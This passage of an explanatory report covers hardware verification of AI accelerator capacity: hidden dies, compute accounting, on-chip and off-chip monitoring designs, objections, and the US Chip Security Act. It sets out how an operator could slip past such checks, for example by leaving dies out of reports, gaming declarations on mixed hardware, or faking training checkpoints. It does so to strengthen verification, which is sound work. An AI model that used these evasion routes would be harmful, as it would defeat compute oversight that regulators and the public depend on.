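The operator could try to explain the energy use by claiming that die A did all the work. That would take 110% of the hour at the average clock, which is impossible, but 99% at the highest permitted clock, which is just possible. The verifier therefore needs the number of cycles the die ran as well as its clock limit.

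An idle die is much easier to hide. If die B did nothing for the hour, its small power draw could pass as overhead, and die A would send it no traffic unless die A used memory attached to die B. Only the missing signature, or an inspector who counted the dies, would reveal that the package had twice the reported capacity.

Leaving the collective engine out of the report would barely change the operation count, since the engine's additions amount to about 0.006% of the reported operations. If the engine drew 20 watts, it would use 72 kilojoules in an hour, well within the energy range. The traffic figures would hint at the omission, because 360 TB arrived at the I/O die and never reached a compute die. In a ring all-reduce, an engine could add incoming partial sums to local data and send the results on. But an I/O die that only forwarded traffic for other accelerators would produce the same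 figures.

| Left out of the report | Time check | Energy check | Traffic check | Die signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die B, working | no sign | 402 kJ unexplained | 2,000 TB sent to an unlisted die | one missing |
| Die B, idle | no sign | no sign | perhaps no sign | one missing |
| Collective engine | no sign | no sign | 360 TB unexplained | no sign |

The signatures don't reveal the missing engine because the I/O die is present and signs as usual. The verifier needs the die's design or a scan of it to learn what it contains. This matters most if the "engine" is really a matrix processor, which could perform the 1.26 × 10^18 hidden FP8 operations without failing the energy check.

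### Compute accounting

A single package's report can be consistent even if the operator lies about what the work was. Compute accounting compares an operator's total chip use with the use its declared jobs can explain. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with sensors outside the chips.

The simplest counts the hours for which the chips were active, then calculates how many of those hours the declared work needed:

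hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The verifier assumes that the operator ran the work at the highest realistic utilisation, because a lower figure would let the operator claim more hours than the work needed. At 50%, the hypothetical package's work accounts for 0.99 of its hour. At 60%, it accounts for only 0.82, which leaves an honest operator with about 11 unexplained minutes. To avoid false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest using a utilisation that operators can achieve in practice and helping them reach it.

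The formula can't check the peak figure because it depends on it. If the operator leaves out die B and its work, the declared operations and the peak both fall by half, so the result is still 0.99 and the account still balances. Compute accounting therefore can't begin without the die identities, active units and clock limit from the specification.

Another approach is to estimate how many operations the chips executed and compare that with the number the declared work required. The verifier has to account for recomputation, which can mean that chips execute eight operations for every six required. Allowing no recomputation would be safest for the verifier, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this would make training considerably less efficient. They propose estimating the executed operations from power and other physical measurements. Signed operation counts for each number format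 would replace most of that estimate.

The verifier could also compare the pattern of power or data traffic with patterns from verified jobs, and count the hours that match. This method needs fine-grained readings but less knowledge of how many operations each job takes. An operator might defeat it by running a job in fewer hours while preserving its pattern.

All three methods require evidence that the declared jobs were real. The operator could inflate its declared use by submitting the same job twice, adding computations to the code without running them, or declaring results that it could predict with less compute. Verifiers can look for duplicates and ask for intermediate results. Baker and colleagues expect the computations that were never run to be the hardest to detect.

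Mixed hardware creates another loophole when a verifier relies on physical measurements that fit more than one job. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare the slower job on each server, for a total of 200 operations, but run the faster one and do 400. It could then present the declared results and secretly use the other 200 operations. Requiring operators to account for their servers as if they had assigned jobs efficiently would remove the advantage. Signed operation counts from every die would directly show the gap between declared and actual work.

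With secure monitoring on the chip, each job could produce a signed certificate of the model, the data and the computation it used. If the operator withheld the certificate for a forbidden job, the remaining certificates would account for less than the chips' total use.

### Where to put the monitoring hardware

The specification could be built into the accelerator or into equipment around it. O'Gara and colleagues use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for policy functions that rely on hardware features, including those of network cards and switches. Some of these mechanisms might need only new firmware or drivers, but adding a missing counter or a key for each die would normally require a new chip.

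Changing the die gives the monitor direct access to the arithmetic units. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each tracking an allowance of authorised computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's total. With so many blocks, disabling one doesn't defeat the system, but an attacker who has the chip can reach all of them.

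A secure module beside the die would be easier to protect. In a proposal called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a separate "guarantee processor" sits between the accelerator and everything else and monitors the instructions and data that pass between them. Its designers recommend building it from open-source security components that all parties can examine. The module can monitor only what reaches it, so it would have to infer from the program and data how many operations the die performed. It would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator.

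The FlexHEG proposal puts the accelerator and the module inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which could erase secret keys or blow fuses if someone broke in. A tamper-evident enclosure is less ambitious because it only has to show inspectors that someone has opened it. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for an international agreement, as in nuclear inspections, where the aim is to make cheating detectable. An enclosure can stop an operator from bypassing the meters and modules inside, although it doesn't measure anything.

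Off-chip systems leave the accelerator alone. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, network taps and re-execution work together:

1. Taps record random samples of the data passing between servers, including the small programs, called kernels, that the accelerators run.
2. On a separate cluster that both sides have secured, the verifier reruns some kernels to confirm that their instructions do what the operator claims.
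3. The verifier checks whether the recorded kernels and data match the declared program.
4. It reruns short segments of the declared training, starting from saved copies of the model, and compares the results with the operator's.

Nobody has yet solved the third step. Storage is also a problem, since a tap carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. The operator might also skip the training and invent saved copies that pass the rerun, so the verifier needs further tests, such as requiring a random order for the training data. Even a perfect rerun would not verify the chips' capacity.

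Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. "Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The table applies those ratings to the four routes where they fit:

| Route | Works with existing accelerators | Rating | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters and keys in the die | no | requires R&D | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread |
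| Secure module beside the die | perhaps, with new boards | requires R&D | several years for strong physical security |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | yes | inspections deployable now; enclosure not rated separately | no estimate |
| Network taps and re-execution | yes, for taps between servers | re-execution requires R&D | no estimate |

The lead time for the die comes from an estimate by Aarne and colleagues, which Ansari cites. A leading chip company that began work in January 2027 therefore could not ship the new design before about mid-2028, and might need until early 2031. The design would become widespread between 2032 and 2035. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version of their module is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the rules they can check.

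A verifier who needs an answer sooner has to begin with equipment outside the chip. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though they warn that small margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every accelerator, which would mean millions of devices. A verifier could reasonably start with inspections, seals and power meters, and ask for signed counters in the next chip design. The outside meters would still be useful once those counters arrive, since they can reveal a counter that has stopped or a die that is missing from the report.

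### Objections to built-in monitoring

Operators have good reasons not to share detailed telemetry. Operation counts by format could reveal that a developer has learned to train in FP4, and traffic between dies could show how it divides its models. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance. A capacity report can avoid much of this by giving weekly totals instead of per-second readings, and the fields that determine capacity reveal nothing about the operator's work. Compute accounting does need sensitive data, so Baker and colleagues propose running the checks on secured machines that release little more than a pass or a fail.

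Security is harder to settle, because secure hardware has a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Flaws in a chip's permanent start-up code can be impossible to repair. But iPhones have become much harder to break into since the mid-2010s, so a company that makes security a priority can improve. A small, separate security chip is also easier to test than a whole accelerator.

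The added transistors cost little, but the extra checks can slow the accelerator or delay its release, and chips already in use would have to stay outside the system or be replaced. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is a strong reason to add monitoring only to new designs and to use external equipment for existing chips.

Many governments would worry most about remote control. Some proposals combine monitoring with licences that a chip must renew to keep working. In one scheme Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its performance. A state that depended on foreign chips would therefore give the licensor power over its data centres. Ansari sees this as a political objection that better engineering can't remove.

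Its force depends on whether the mechanism can issue commands or only report. The specification above doesn't require an off-switch, but the operator would still want proof that no later firmware update could add one, and would need to inspect the design as closely as the verifier does. If an agreement includes licences, it could require several governments to approve a shutdown together. Baker and colleagues also describe a version in which the operator's own chips issue the licences while the verifier watches, so the verifier learns which chips are running but can't stop them.

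Chipmakers' public objections have focused on tracking where chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's representatives said otherwise in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

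NVIDIA has since provided some evidence that location tracking is practical. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. Signed operation counts are a different engineering problem, and neither Foster's account nor the software is evidence that they would be easy.

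### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

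By early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Eastland reports that the last congressional leader whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for more than half a century.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that those being inspected could move incriminating items off-site before a predictable audit. The same problem affects every inspection that depends on a count. The text also limits the requirement to techniques feasible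 on the day the bill becomes law, which would seem to exclude counters that no chip yet has.

A server can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of servers for such checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

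The act concerns where chips are, and a chip could prove its location without revealing how many of its blocks are active, how fast its clock can run or whether its package contains a second, idle die. The act could still help a capacity verifier count packages. If every exported accelerator had to identify itself or appear in an audited inventory, an operator would find it harder to hide a few thousand of them.
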